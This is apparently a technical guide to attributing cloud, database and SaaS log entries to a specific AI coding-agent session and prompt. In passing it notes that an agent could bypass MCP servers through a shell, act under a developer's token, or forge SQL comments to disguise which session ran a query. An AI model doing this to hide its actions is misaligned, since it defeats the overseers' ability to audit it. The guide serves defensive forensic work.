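The rerun may still execute different code. The README's first example loads the AWS action from `@main`, the latest version its developers published. GitHub's sample specifies the action by its full commit hash, which is safer and lets the investigator identify exactly which code ran.

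### Batched merges

Tomas merges pull request 482, which contains the agent's change, at 11:40. A colleague merges 483 a minute later, and the pipeline skips to the newest commit. The run that deploys the agent's change then lists only the commit from 483. A search for runs of `b7d2`, the commit from 482, returns a cancelled run or nothing, although its change is live. A merge queue, which tests and merges several pull requests as a group, can have the same effect.

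The investigator should therefore treat a deployment as a range of commits. `git log` can list everything between the previous successful deployment and this one, and the plan or the file's history can narrow the list to the commit that changed `report-runner`. The cloud entry alone isn't enough to tell the two pull requests apart, because one run made both changes with the same credentials.

### Mutable tags

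Container images usually have a readable tag such as `v1.2`, and many registries let people move a tag to a different image. DevGuard's *Provenance Tracking* gives the example of a team that wants to know whether an image contains yesterday's fix. The team can't tell from the tag whether the build came before or after the merge.

The deployment settings show `v1.2` on both Monday and Friday, but the digests of the running containers differ. An investigator who looks up the tag's current digest can end up with the wrong image, and so the wrong commit and agent session. The pipeline should deploy by digest. If it can't, it should at least record the digest at the time of deployment, since the registry may not keep a history of where the tag pointed.

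### Manual deployments

Someone can start the deployment workflow by hand, without merging anything. GitHub then sets `event_name` to `workflow_dispatch` and `actor` to the account that started it. The run may use an unmerged branch, so there may be no approved pull request for the deployed code. An agent with Ines's GitHub token can also start a run this way, and `actor` will be `ines`. The only evidence that the agent started it may be a tool call in the session record.

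A person or an agent can also bypass the pipeline and change the role from a laptop. The cloud log then has an entry with no matching run, usually under a role other than the pipeline's or a session name that doesn't fit the shop's pattern. The next Terraform plan often reveals the change too, by proposing to reverse something nobody committed. If the shop reserves `deploy` for the pipeline and gives every run a distinct session name, it can search for such entries automatically instead of waiting for someone to notice the plan.

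## Tracing a cloud API call or policy change

An agent can change a cloud policy by calling the cloud API during its session or by editing a file that a pipeline applies later. After a direct call, the investigator should look for a session that was active at the time of the call. After a pipeline change, the session may have ended days earlier, so the investigator should trace the change to the pipeline run, then to the commit, and then to the session.

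### Telling the two routes apart

One CloudTrail entry is usually enough to identify the route. Here is what the entry for the change to `report-runner` would contain if the pipeline had made it, and if the coding agent had made it directly in one of three ways:

| Field | Pipeline | Agent, using an MCP server that AWS runs | Agent, using an MCP server that the shop runs | Agent, using a shell on Ines's laptop |
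|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | `deploy` | Ines's role | The server's role | Ines's role |
| `invokedBy` | Absent | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` | Absent | Absent |
| `sourceIPAddress` | The build machine | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` | The server | The laptop |
| `userAgent` | Terraform | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` | The server's software | AWS's command-line tool, or a script |

The investigator can check the fields in this order:

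1. If `invokedBy` ends in `-mcp.amazonaws.com`, the request came through one of AWS's own MCP servers.
2. If the role is `deploy` and the session name fits the pipeline's pattern, open the run and confirm that it made the change.
3. If the role belongs to one of the shop's MCP servers, go to that server's log.
4. Otherwise, a person, a script or an agent with a shell made the call. Search the session records for shell commands at that time.

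The last case is the hardest to trace. AWS warns that an agent with a shell can bypass MCP servers and send requests with the developer's existing credentials. The log entry then looks the same as if Ines had typed the command. The user agent string doesn't prove whether Ines or the agent sent the request, because the calling program supplies it.

A pipeline entry doesn't show whether an agent was involved either. It would be identical if Tomas had written the change by hand, so the investigator needs the commit to find out.

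### Reading the entry field by field

With the session name fixed as in the previous section, the main part of the 11:46 entry might be:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T11:46:08Z",
  "eventSource": "iam.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "PutRolePolicy",
  "awsRegion": "us-east-1",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/deploy/gha-456789-9034-1",
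    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "deploy" },
      "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-09-14T11:45:52Z" }
    }
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.64",
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleName": "report-runner",
    "policyDocument": "(the new permissions)"
  }
}
```

| Field | What it shows | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
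| `eventTime` | When the request finished | It is in UTC, and the session record may use local time |
| `eventName`, `requestParameters` | The action and the new permissions | Compare the permissions with the edit in `c4e1` |
| `errorCode` (absent here) | The request failed | A refused attempt also leaves an entry |
| `awsRegion` | Where AWS handled the request | Permission changes appear under `us-east-1`, wherever the shop's systems run |
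| `type` | The kind of identity | `AssumedRole` means temporary credentials from a role |
| `arn` | The role, then the session name | The caller chose the session name |
| `accessKeyId` | The temporary key | It can be blank; if present, it leads to the credential request |
| `creationDate` | When AWS issued the credentials | It should fall within the pipeline run |

The `userName` inside `sessionIssuer` is the name of the role, `deploy`, though it is easy to misread as a person's name. The `sourceIdentity` field is meant to identify the person, but the shop's pipeline leaves it out.

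### Source identity

A program can set a source identity when it assumes a role. AWS records the value in the request parameters of the log entry for that call, and in `sessionContext` for every later call made with the same credentials. The value also persists when the role changes. In a test by Red Canary, a security company, a user set it when assuming one role and then switched to another without setting it again, and CloudTrail still showed the value in calls made under the second role.

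AWS's *Monitoring and observability* describes the use of this field in FinOps Agent, a preview product that analyses cloud costs. People who use the agent's web application share one role, but each person's unique ID goes into `sourceIdentity`. When the agent calls another AWS service, it switches to a different role but keeps the same source identity. An investigator can filter CloudTrail by that ID to find the AWS calls the agent made for one person. The agent records the conversation and its tool calls in a separate journal, not in CloudTrail.

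Even this arrangement may not identify one person. The ID starts with `AIDA` for an individual cloud user and `AROA` for someone using a role. If several people share the role, its ID alone may not distinguish them.

For direct calls, the shop's harness could take on a role called `agent-cloud` before each session starts, with `sess-71` as the session name and `ines` as the source identity. Every entry would then contain both the session and the person:

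```
arn              .../assumed-role/agent-cloud/sess-71
sourceIdentity   ines
```

A role's trust policy can require a source identity with the `sts:SourceIdentity` condition (AWS). The policy should restrict the accepted values, since a rule that accepts any value would also accept `tomas`. The harness should make the request, and the agent shouldn't have access to credentials that would let it make its own.

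The pipeline's GitHub token contains Tomas's name and not Ines's, so copying that name into `sourceIdentity` would make the task look like his. It's better to leave the field out and trace the run back to the commit.

### The mark from AWS's own MCP servers

AWS runs several MCP servers for its customers. The general one has a tool, `aws___call_aws`, that can perform any AWS operation, as AWS explains. When one of these servers passes on an agent's request, it adds two context keys, which are facts that AWS's permission rules can check:

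| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` | `true` |
| `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` | The server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` |

A company can use the keys to let agents read files but not delete them, even when the agent and the developer share a role. AWS adds the keys itself, so the caller can't fake them, but it adds them only to requests that go through the MCP servers it manages. Requests from an open-source AWS MCP server that a company runs on its own machine don't carry the keys, and neither do commands run from a shell.

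The keys are used in the permission check, and AWS's sources differ on where their effect appears in the log. The AWS post on securing agent access says the server's name appears in `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent`, and includes a sample entry. The AWS documentation for the MCP server of SageMaker Unified Studio, a data and AI product, has a sample with the server's name in the same three fields. But an AWS training exercise, *CloudTrail*, tells students to look for `CalledViaAWSMCP` in `additionalEventData`. Neither sample has it there, and the exercise doesn't include a sample entry. The samples are better evidence, so the investigator should search `invokedBy`.

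The keys themselves can appear in a field called `eventContext`, but only in an event data store (a searchable form of CloudTrail storage) that someone has configured to include condition keys. Ordinary CloudTrail log files never contain this field.

The entry may also be missing. CloudTrail records management events, such as a change to a role, by default, but it records data events, such as reading a file, only if an administrator turns them on. The AWS security post classes calls through AWS's MCP servers as data events, but the SageMaker sample shows such a call as a management event. If the post is right about permission changes, a company with default logging could find no entry for a change that an agent made through AWS's server. The shop can check by turning on data events, having an agent make a harmless permission change, and seeing which category it falls into.

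The keys show that a request came through an MCP server. AWS presents them as a way to distinguish AI-driven actions from human ones, but a person's script can call the same server and would leave the same mark. The mark also may not carry over to later actions by other services, which may use their own roles.

### Marking calls from a server the shop runs

The shop can attach session tags when its own MCP server assumes a role. AWS's example sets the tag `AccessType` to `AI`. The tags appear under `requestParameters.principalTags` in the log entry for the credential request. AWS suggests using the session name to match that entry to the API calls that follow.

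The session name in AWS's example, `mcp-server-session`, is fixed, so it has the same weakness as the pipeline's default name. If the server requests separate credentials for each agent session, it can use `sess-71` as the session name instead. The shop also has to trust the server's code, since anyone who can modify it can change the tags.

### From the marked call to the agent session

AWS MCP Server also writes an entry of its own for each call to an authenticated tool, separate from the entry for the API call that results. The sample from AWS includes these fields:

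```
eventType                          AwsMcpEvent
eventName                          CallTool
requestParameters.method           call_aws
requestParameters.params           (an exact copy of the MCP request's parameters)
mcpEventDetails.sessionId          sess_xyz789_YXJuOmF3czpp...
mcpEventDetails.executionTimeMs    250
```

The `sessionId` identifies the exchange between the MCP client and AWS's server. It is different from the harness's `sess-71`, so it helps only if the harness also stored it in its session record. In AWS's sample, the last part of the ID is base64-encoded text that decodes to `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:developer`. That may identify the caller, but AWS doesn't document the format, so it isn't safe to rely on.

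The sample also comes from a client using a 2024 version of MCP. The July release has no session header, so the shop should check what `sessionId` contains when its own client connects.

The copied parameters may be more useful because they include `_meta`, where the client can put its `traceparent`. If the copy is exact, as AWS says, the shop's trace identifier should appear in CloudTrail beside the tool call, and an investigator could use it to go directly to prompt `p-1`. The SageMaker sample is encouraging because AWS replaced the tool's arguments with asterisks but left `_meta` readable. However, `_meta` in that sample contains only a progress token, so the shop should test this with a real `traceparent`. This method wouldn't work for a client that sends `traceparent` only as an HTTP header.

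The investigator still has to connect the API call to the tool call that caused it, and AWS documents no shared identifier for the two. AWS defines the API call's `sharedEventID` as a link between copies of one event sent to different accounts. It matches the tool call's `requestID` in the SageMaker samples, but both values are placeholders.

That leaves the caller, the operation and the time. `executionTimeMs` narrows the search: if the tool call took 250 milliseconds and finished at 11:46:08, the API call should have happened in the quarter-second before. The log times in AWS's samples are in whole seconds, so they can't distinguish two identical calls made almost together. If Ines has two agent sessions open under one role session name, the investigator may not be able to tell which one made the call.

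A search can miss an existing entry for two reasons. The client shows a tool as `aws___retrieve_skill`, but CloudTrail records it without the prefix, as `retrieve_skill`. The entry may also be in an unexpected region. Classmethod's *AWS MCP Server has been announced for use in Preview at #AWSreInvent* describes a December 2025 test in which the tester set up the server for `us-west-2` but found its log entries in `us-east-1`. Later versions may behave differently from the preview tested, but searching every region takes little effort.

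### Sign-in sessions for OAuth

AWS MCP Server has accepted OAuth since 9 July, according to Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026). Ines can now approve her agent in a browser instead of giving it a cloud profile. This adds a sign-in session, whose identifier appears in later API entries as `signInSessionArn`. An investigator can use it as follows:

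1. Copy `signInSessionArn` from the API call.
2. Find a `CreateOAuth2Token` entry with the same value. AWS writes one whenever it issues or refreshes a token.
3. Copy the `client_id` from that entry.
4. Find the `AuthorizeOAuth2Access` entry with the same `client_id`. It shows who approved the client and when.

Step 4 uses the client ID because the sample approval entries from AWS don't contain the sign-in session, although AWS says elsewhere that they do. The approval entry also has a redirect address, where the browser goes after approval. An address at `claude.ai` or starting with `cursor://` points to a specific product. An address on the user's own machine, such as `127.0.0.1`, shows only that the client was a local program.

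A sign-in session can cover more than one agent session, because the client can renew its access for up to 12 hours and AWS may reuse a sign-in that Ines already had open (AWS). An investigator can therefore trace the identifier to the person but not to `sess-71`. An automated agent can also get a token with AWS credentials it already has. This involves no browser approval, so there is no approval entry.

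An administrator can also use the identifier to stop an agent. If they revoke the client's refresh token, its current access token can still work for up to an hour. A policy that denies requests from that `signInSessionArn` takes effect sooner and doesn't lock Ines out of her other sign-in sessions.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Azure record much of the same information under other names:

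| What the investigator needs | AWS CloudTrail | Google Cloud audit logs | Azure Activity Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission change | `PutRolePolicy` and similar actions | `SetIamPolicy` | `Microsoft.Authorization/roleAssignments/write` |
| The account that made the call | `userIdentity` | `principalEmail` or `principalSubject` | `caller` |
| The identity behind a shared account | `sourceIdentity`, if configured | `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` | `claims`, copied from the caller's token |
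| A value the harness can set | Role session name | Request reason, sent in a header | Client request ID, sent in a header |

Google's `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` field is the most helpful of these for a pipeline. When one identity borrows a service account, `principalEmail` contains the service account, and the delegation field lists the identities that borrowed it, in order. If a GitHub workflow logs in this way, the entry for the permission change can include the workflow's subject. In AWS, the investigator has to look for the subject in a separate entry for the credential request.

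If an agent has its own Google Cloud principal, the investigator should look for it in `principalSubject`, since the principal may have no email address. As with other agent identities, this can identify the agent but not the session. To record the session, the harness could put `sess-71` in the request reason, a field Google provides for notes such as a support ticket number. The caller writes the reason, so the investigator should check it rather than treat it as proof.

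In the Azure Activity Log, the `caller` field contains a user's sign-in name or the ID of a software account. The `claims` field shows more about the token, which helps when the ID is unfamiliar. The log covers changes to resources but not reads, so an agent that only read a policy would leave no entry.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent records its actions in Application Insights, separately from the Activity Log, with an event for each Azure CLI command it runs. An investigator who starts from a change in the Activity Log has to find the matching command in Application Insights, and can then use its `ThreadId` to open the conversation. Both stores have a correlation ID, but Microsoft describes the agent's `CorrelationId` only as a short ID for grouping logs, so an investigator should test whether it matches the Activity Log's `correlationId` before relying on it.

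### The full trace for the example

The shop's trace works from end to end once the pipeline puts the run ID in its session name and the harness adds a trailer to each commit. Starting from the cloud entry at 11:46, the investigator would find:

| Step | Log | What it shows | Field that leads to the next step | If that field is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy change | CloudTrail, `PutRolePolicy` | `deploy` let `report-runner` read every bucket | `accessKeyId` | Some session of `deploy` made the change; use the session name to look for the run |
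| Role session | CloudTrail, credential request | A production job in `shop/infra` obtained the credentials | Session name `gha-456789-9034-1` | The repository is known but not the run; compare run times |
| Pipeline run | GitHub Actions, run 9034, attempt 1 | The run applied the change after Tomas's merge | Commit `b7d2` | The run is known but not the code it used; check deployment 311 |
| Commit | Git history and pull request 482 | `b7d2` contains `c4e1`, which changed the role | Trailer `Agent-Session: sess-71` | The edit is known, but not whether an agent or a person made it |
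| Agent session | Session record for `sess-71` | The agent edited the role's file, and `call-18` opened the pull request | Prompt ID `p-1` | The agent's work is known but not which request started it |
| Prompt | Session record, entry `p-1` | At 09:12, Ines asked for a repair to the returns report | None; the trace ends here | If the text is missing, Ines's request is known only by its time and sender |

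The investigator should still check the session name against the run's login, the trailer against the tool calls in `sess-71`, and the permissions in the cloud entry against the edit in `c4e1`. If the permissions differ, the pipeline may have also applied someone else's change, or someone may have edited the file after the agent did.

If the agent had called AWS directly, there would be no pipeline or commit to trace. The `arn` would contain `agent-cloud/sess-71`, so the investigator could immediately open the session record and look for the tool call with the same permissions. But there would also be no pull request, plan or approval by Tomas, so the session record might be the only evidence of why the change happened.

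## Tracing database queries and actions in SaaS applications

The database entry for the agent's 11:52 query of the customer table doesn't identify `sess-71`, and its connection number can lead an investigator to the wrong session.

### Why a shared connection hides the agent

Opening a database connection takes time, so programs that query often keep several connections open in a pool. When the shop's MCP server receives a tool call, it borrows a free connection, runs the query and returns the connection to the pool. Every connection logged in as `svc_reports`, perhaps hours earlier. Part of the log might read:

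```
11:52:05  [20417]  svc_reports  SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE status = 'returned'
11:52:07  [20417]  svc_reports  SELECT * FROM customers LIMIT 40
11:52:08  [20431]  svc_reports  SELECT count(*) FROM returns
```

The first two queries used connection 20417, but the first came from an agent session that Tomas started and the second from `sess-71`. An investigator who groups entries by connection would mix the two sessions. The login record doesn't help, because it shows when the pool opened the connection, not who borrowed it. The vendor hoop.dev argues that an audit log has to tie each statement to one identity, not to a shared connection.

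### Four ways to mark a query

| Remedy | Where it appears | Who can change it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL comment | In the logged query text | Whoever writes or forwards the SQL | A little code; text that changes every time can stop a driver from reusing prepared queries |
| Session variable, such as PostgreSQL's application name | In the log line, if an administrator adds it | Any program using the connection | An extra command each time a program borrows a connection |
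| Query tag or job label | In a field of its own | The program that sends the query | Driver support, and limits on length and characters |
| Separate database identity | In the user field | An administrator; anyone with the credential can use it | More accounts to manage, and a separate pool for each |

The shop should give its agents their own database account and also mark each query. The account distinguishes the agents' queries from the dashboards' and lets the shop restrict or block the agents. It doesn't distinguish one session from another unless the shop creates an account for every session, which would defeat the purpose of pooling.

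Session variables are risky with a connection pool. If the server sets the application name to `sess-71` and doesn't clear it, the next query on that connection gets the same name, whoever sent it. In PostgreSQL, `SET LOCAL` avoids this because the value lasts only until the end of the transaction.

The MCP server is a good place to add the mark because it has access to the call it is handling. sysdesign-wiki's *Tool-tagged query attribution* describes a server for Lakebase, a database service, that tags every statement with the tool that produced it. The shop would also need to add the session or trace identifier to the tag, since many sessions use the same tool.

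### The customer query with and without a comment

PostgreSQL doesn't log ordinary queries by default, and its standard log prefix contains only the time and a process number. Suppose the shop has turned on query logging and added the account name. Without a comment, the entry is:

```
11:52:07 [20417] svc_reports LOG: statement: SELECT * FROM customers LIMIT 40
```

If the MCP server adds the session and the trace identifier it received from the harness, the entry becomes:

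```
11:52:07 [20417] svc_reports LOG: statement: SELECT * FROM customers LIMIT 40
  /*agent_session='sess-71',
    traceparent='00-9f3c1b7ae24d4c5f8a60d1e75b2c9043-51d0c8e7a3f2b694-01'*/
```

The investigator can now find the tool call:

1. Search the session records for the trace ID that starts with `9f3c1b7a`. It belongs to prompt `p-1` in `sess-71`.
2. Find the span `51d0c8e7a3f2b694` in that trace. This is `call-23`.
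3. Compare `call-23` with the SQL. The model asked for `query_customers` with a limit of 40, which matches.
4. Find the same trace ID in the MCP server's log, and check that the validated token there names the coding agent and Ines.

If the SQL in step 3 had no limit, either the server's code widened the request or someone copied the comment from another query.

If the agent has a tool that accepts raw SQL, the model can easily forge the comment by writing its own, or change a session variable with a `SET` command. The server should reject such commands, remove any existing comments and then add its own. It should also check the format of the incoming `traceparent`, because a value containing `*/` could end the comment early and let the rest run as SQL.

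The investigator should look for the comment in the log rather than in PostgreSQL's `pg_stat_statements` extension. The extension combines similar queries and keeps the text of only one, so the comment it shows may come from someone else's query.

### What four databases record

| | Who ran the query | Whose rights it used | Sign of an agent | Mark set by the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Login name, if the log prefix includes it | Not in the standard log line | None | Comment or application name |
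| Snowflake | `user_name` | `role_name` | `agent_type` | `query_tag` |
| BigQuery | `user_email`, `principal_subject` | No separate column | A label, if the query came through Google's MCP server | `labels` |
| Databricks | `executed_by` | `executed_as` | An ID for its own Genie agents | `query_tags` |

Of the four, Databricks separates the two parties most clearly. Its *Query history system table reference* defines `executed_by` as the user who ran the statement and `executed_as` as the user or service account whose privilege it used. However, both fields record Databricks accounts. If the shop's server logs in as `svc_reports` and uses that account's own rights, both fields contain `svc_reports`, not Ines's name. Snowflake's `role_name` is a set of permissions, not a person. A PostgreSQL connection can switch roles, but the log line keeps the original login name.

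**Snowflake** goes furthest in marking agents. Its *Agent identity* lists three ways to get an outside agent recognised: a special `SERVICE_AGENT` user, an OAuth integration with `IS_AGENTIC = TRUE`, or a token exchange that declares the actor to be an agent. The agent's queries then have `EXTERNAL_AGENT` in the `agent_type` column. With the OAuth methods, the session still belongs to the user, so the entry would identify Ines and show that an agent was acting for her.

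It wouldn't show which agent. A second view, which records access to tables and other objects, lists the chain of agents from the nearest to the top-level one. But the ID and name are both blank for an external agent, according to Snowflake's release note *Aug 3, 2026* (2026). The shop therefore still needs a query tag, which can hold up to 2,000 characters of any kind (Whitestone, *Snowflake query tags for enhanced monitoring*, 2023).

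A blank `agent_type` doesn't prove that a person ran the query, because Snowflake doesn't recognise an agent that uses only a user's programmatic access token. Older entries may also be blank because Snowflake began rolling out the column only on 27 July 2026 (Snowflake, *Jul 27, 2026*, 2026).

The entry may also be missing. According to Snowflake's *QUERY_HISTORY view*, short queries on hybrid tables, which are meant for fast, small operations, often leave no individual record. The agent's request for forty customers could be one of these queries. Snowflake has a view with aggregate figures for them, but it doesn't help trace an individual query.

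**BigQuery** calls its marks job labels. According to Google Cloud's *Add labels to resources*, nobody can add or change a label once the program has submitted the job, so labels are harder to alter afterwards than a comment in a text file. They also appear in the billing data, where more people may see them. A program can set one label for a whole database session to cover several queries in a row, but it risks leaving an old value in place, as with a PostgreSQL session variable.

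Google's MCP server for BigQuery labels every query it runs with `goog-mcp-server: true`. This shows that the query came through the server, but not which agent session sent it. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* says that a request can also include custom labels, so the harness could add `agent_session: sess-71`, replacing any value the model wrote there. The session label matters most for fast queries, because the server may return their results without a job ID, leaving the harness with no database identifier to store.

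An investigator also needs the right view of the job history. Google Cloud's *JOBS_BY_USER view* shows investigators only the jobs they submitted themselves, so they won't find the agent's query there even if the project's full history contains it.

**Databricks** accepts tags for a whole database session or, through its API and some connectors, for one statement. The shop should use statement tags with its pool. Microsoft's *Query tags*, written for the Azure version, lists a limit of 20 tags per query, a limit of 128 characters for each key or value, and a ban on hyphens in keys. If the shop used `agent-session` as a key in a connection setting, Databricks would discard the tag, add `tag_invalid`, and still run the query normally. `agent_session` works in both Databricks and BigQuery.

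Databricks stores tags as plain text and may copy them worldwide, so they shouldn't contain Ines's email address. Tags still have an advantage over comments, because Databricks hides query text, including any comments in it, from most users by default. A comment at the end of a very long query would also be lost in Snowflake, which cuts off the query text after 100,000 characters.

### Which rows the model received

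The tag proves that `call-23` ran `SELECT * FROM customers LIMIT 40`. It doesn't show which forty customers the model saw.

Running the query again won't establish which forty rows it returned at 11:52, because the table may have changed since then. The query also doesn't specify an order, so the database can return a different forty rows even if nothing has changed. Some databases can show a table as it stood at an earlier time, but only for a limited period, and the query could still return different rows from that earlier version.

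A query's result can also depend on who runs it. Snowflake lets an administrator mask a sensitive column whenever an agent is active, even if the user could normally read it. If the shop masks phone numbers this way and an investigator repeats the query from her own account, she will see phone numbers that the agent never received.

Logged query text sometimes omits the values that identify which records were requested. A program often sends a query such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = ?` and supplies the customer ID separately. Snowflake can store these values in `bind_values`, but an administrator can turn off access to them. Databricks has a similar column, `query_parameters`.

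All three cloud databases can report how many rows a query produced, but the model may have received a different number. Google's MCP server can return results in pages, so an agent may fetch only the first few hundred of a query's 5,000 rows. The server or the harness may shorten the result further. BigQuery's job history also leaves the list of tables empty when a result comes from the cache.

The best evidence is therefore the tool result in the session record. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent 요청 모니터링* describes a separate event table that stores full tool inputs and outputs for agents that run inside Snowflake. Reading them unredacted requires a special privilege. The shop's agent runs outside Snowflake, so the shop has to store the result itself. If the shop doesn't want a second copy of its customers' details, its MCP server could log only which customer IDs and columns it returned, which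 would be enough to work out whose data the agent received.

### What a SaaS customer can obtain

SaaS (software as a service) is software that a vendor runs and customers use over the internet. The shop can change the logging of a database it runs itself, but a SaaS vendor decides which fields its log contains, how soon entries appear and how long it keeps them. The customer can choose which credential the agent uses, turn on the optional logs its plan includes, and copy entries to its own storage before they expire. The customer can also send a `traceparent` with each request, but can't make the vendor log it.

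The cloud databases above have some of the same limits. Snowflake's yearlong query history can lag by up to 45 minutes, so someone who searches at noon for the 11:52 query may wrongly conclude that it never ran. A separate function covers only the past 7 days. The web page shows up to 14 days of queries, according to Snowflake's *Monitor query activity with Query History*, so an investigator who relies on that page could think that Snowflake had already deleted a three-week-old entry.

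### Datadog: the agent and the person in one entry

Datadog is a monitoring service with several AI agents of its own. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes an audit trail that can name both the agent and the person who authorised it. If Ines asked Bits Chat, one of these agents, to change an alert, the entry would include:

```
usr.name         Bits Chat
delegator.name   Ines
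evt.actor.mode   interactive
```

`interactive` means that a user was present and approved the action. In `autonomous` mode, a system event triggered the agent and there is no delegator.

The `usr` field contains the agent here, whereas GitHub's `user` field contains the person. A search for Ines's ID in `usr` would therefore find only what she did herself. To include what agents did for her, the investigator has to search for records with her ID in either `usr.id` or `delegator.id`.

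Even this search misses some actions, because Datadog is adding the fields one agent and one type of action at a time. Bits Chat has them on its full page but not yet in the small chat panel that opens over other pages. Agents made with Datadog's agent builder don't have them.

Agents from other companies also lack these fields. If the shop's coding agent used an API key, Datadog would log its actions the same way as those of any other program using that key. If it went through Datadog's MCP server instead, the entry would have an `is_mcp_call` field and a link to other events from the same MCP session. The investigator would still have to match that MCP session to `sess-71`, and the harness may not have stored an identifier for it.

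### Microsoft 365: following a token

Microsoft takes a different approach, with identifiers that link an action to the sign-in behind it. Entra puts two of them in its access tokens. The session ID covers everything that follows from one interactive sign-in, and the unique token identifier covers a single token. Microsoft records both in five kinds of log, under different names:

| Log | Session ID | Token identifier |
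|---|---|---|
| Entra sign-ins | Session ID | Unique Token Identifier |
| Microsoft Graph activity | `SessionId` | `SignInActivityId` |
| Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams | `AADSessionId` | `UniqueTokenId` |

Graph is the general interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. Suppose an agent deletes an email from Ines's mailbox. The investigator could trace it as follows:

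1. Copy `UniqueTokenId` from the Exchange entry for the deletion.
2. Find the Entra sign-in entry with the same value. It can show which account and application received the token.
3. Search the other logs for the same token identifier to see what else the program did with it.
4. Widen the search to the session ID if the program may have used several tokens.

Step 2 has to include non-interactive and software sign-ins, which Microsoft keeps in separate tables. Agents often obtain tokens without a person present, so a search of ordinary user sign-ins can easily miss their activity.

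The session ID is often too broad to separate Ines's actions from her agent's. All tokens that descend from one sign-in inherit it, so if Outlook and the agent both rely on her laptop sign-in, their actions have the same session ID. The token identifier is more precise. If the harness can read this identifier, it should store it beside `sess-71` so that the investigator can link the Exchange entry to the exact agent session. One token can serve many tool calls, so the investigator would then look in that session for the call that deleted the email.

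An agent that signs in without a user may have only the token identifier, because an interactive sign-in creates the session ID. Microsoft says both identifiers can be missing from Exchange entries that are aggregated or that background processes generate. Graph activity logs can also be unavailable, because an administrator has to send them to a Log Analytics workspace before anyone can query them there.

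### An action that crosses two vendors

Microsoft's identifiers work because one company issues the tokens and runs the services that log them. Suppose instead that Ines asks the agent to copy a list of returns from Google Drive into a customer's case in Salesforce. Google logs that someone opened a file, and Salesforce logs that someone changed a case. Both entries may contain Ines's email address, but they have no identifier showing that they belong to the same task.

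Auth0 discusses a similar agent that uses both Google and Salesforce. If the agent gets its tokens from Auth0's Token Vault, Auth0 can log Ines's original permission, each token retrieval or refresh, and any change in the permissions. The shop can attach the agent's run ID to these steps in its own systems, but Google and Salesforce may not record the ID.

The session record has to make the connection. It should contain the Drive file's ID in one tool call and the Salesforce case number in a later one, along with any request IDs that the vendors returned. An investigator who starts from the Salesforce entry can search for the case number, open the session and find the earlier call that read the file. The vendors' logs can then confirm each end:

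| Where to ask | What to ask for | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Entries for the file, with the account, application, network address and time | Whether a program read the file, and which one |
| Salesforce | Entries for the case, with the same details and any request ID | Which program changed the case |
| Auth0 | Token retrievals, permissions and approvals | Whether the agent obtained access to both services |

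The application is the most useful detail to request, because it can distinguish the agent from Ines's browser even when the account is hers. The investigator should include the file ID, the case number, and the exact time and time zone so that the vendor's staff can find the right entries. A vendor may refuse to provide more than its standard log. Neither vendor can show that the text in the case came from the file unless it kept the contents.

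Each vendor also deletes entries on its own schedule. The shop should export both logs as soon as it suspects a problem and ask the vendors to preserve anything it can't export. Before letting an agent use a new service, the shop should test whether the service's log identifies the application. If the log doesn't, the shop should give the agent its own account there.

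## Finding the link when no identifier was passed on

If the shop's MCP server had added no comment to its SQL and kept no log of the tokens it received, the database entry for the customer query would contain only a time, an account, an address and some SQL. The investigator would have to infer which session the query came from.

An action logged without an identifier may not have come from an agent at all. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the network of small services behind a large video platform, where many calls reach the monitoring system with no recorded parent. Of the 1,088 such calls they inspected, only 15.6% had lost their link to a user's request, while 53.3% either had no request behind them or ran separately on purpose.

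The shop's proportions will differ, but the nightly report and the dashboards also use `svc_reports`, so they are candidates along with the agents' sessions. To find out which calls depended on requests, Dang and colleagues replayed traffic against a service and compared the result with the same service left idle. The shop can more easily check whether the same query also appears on days when no agent ran.

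### The order of work

The investigator should start with exact filters and leave the slow or intrusive ones until last. Assume that unrelated agent sessions send six calls a second through the MCP server, and that one call in 200 reads the customer table:

| Step | What to compare | Unrelated calls left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Credential and network address | `svc_reports`, connecting from the MCP server | 518,400 in the day |
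| 2. Operation and resource | Reads of the customer table | 2,592 in the day |
| 3. Time | Within 2 seconds of 11:52:07 | 0.12 on average |
| 4. Content | Arguments, results, file hashes or diffs | Depends on how unusual the content is |

Step 1 rules out the dashboards if they connect from their own machine, but it can't separate the agents, because they all reach the database from the MCP server's address. A log of the MCP server's incoming connections would help, especially if it includes port numbers. *CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such connection details as a highly accurate way to match a call between two services, because they are unique. A proxy between the services can replace them with its own.

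It's easy to filter too tightly in step 2, because an agent can read the table through a script or a tool whose name doesn't mention customers. Calls with no recorded result should also stay on the list, because the agent may have timed out while the database finished the query. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for running agents, treats such a call as "unknown" and does not allow the software to treat it as having had no effect.

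Step 4 comes last because the investigator has to open session records, which contain other people's prompts. She also needs to find every record. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, warns that scheduled jobs may have their own session files. A sub-agent's transcript often stays on disk after OpenClaw deletes the session from its list. If a tool call appears in another log but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript.

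### How many false matches to expect

Suppose unrelated candidates arrive at a rate of r per second, and the investigator accepts any call within w seconds either side of the log entry. The window is 2w seconds long, so on average it contains

expected false candidates = 2rw

With 6 calls a second and a 2-second margin, that is 2 × 6 × 2 = 24, so time alone is nearly useless here. The filter on operation and table passes 1 in 200, which leaves 24 / 200 = 0.12. If the calls arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no false candidate is

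e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.89

or 89%.

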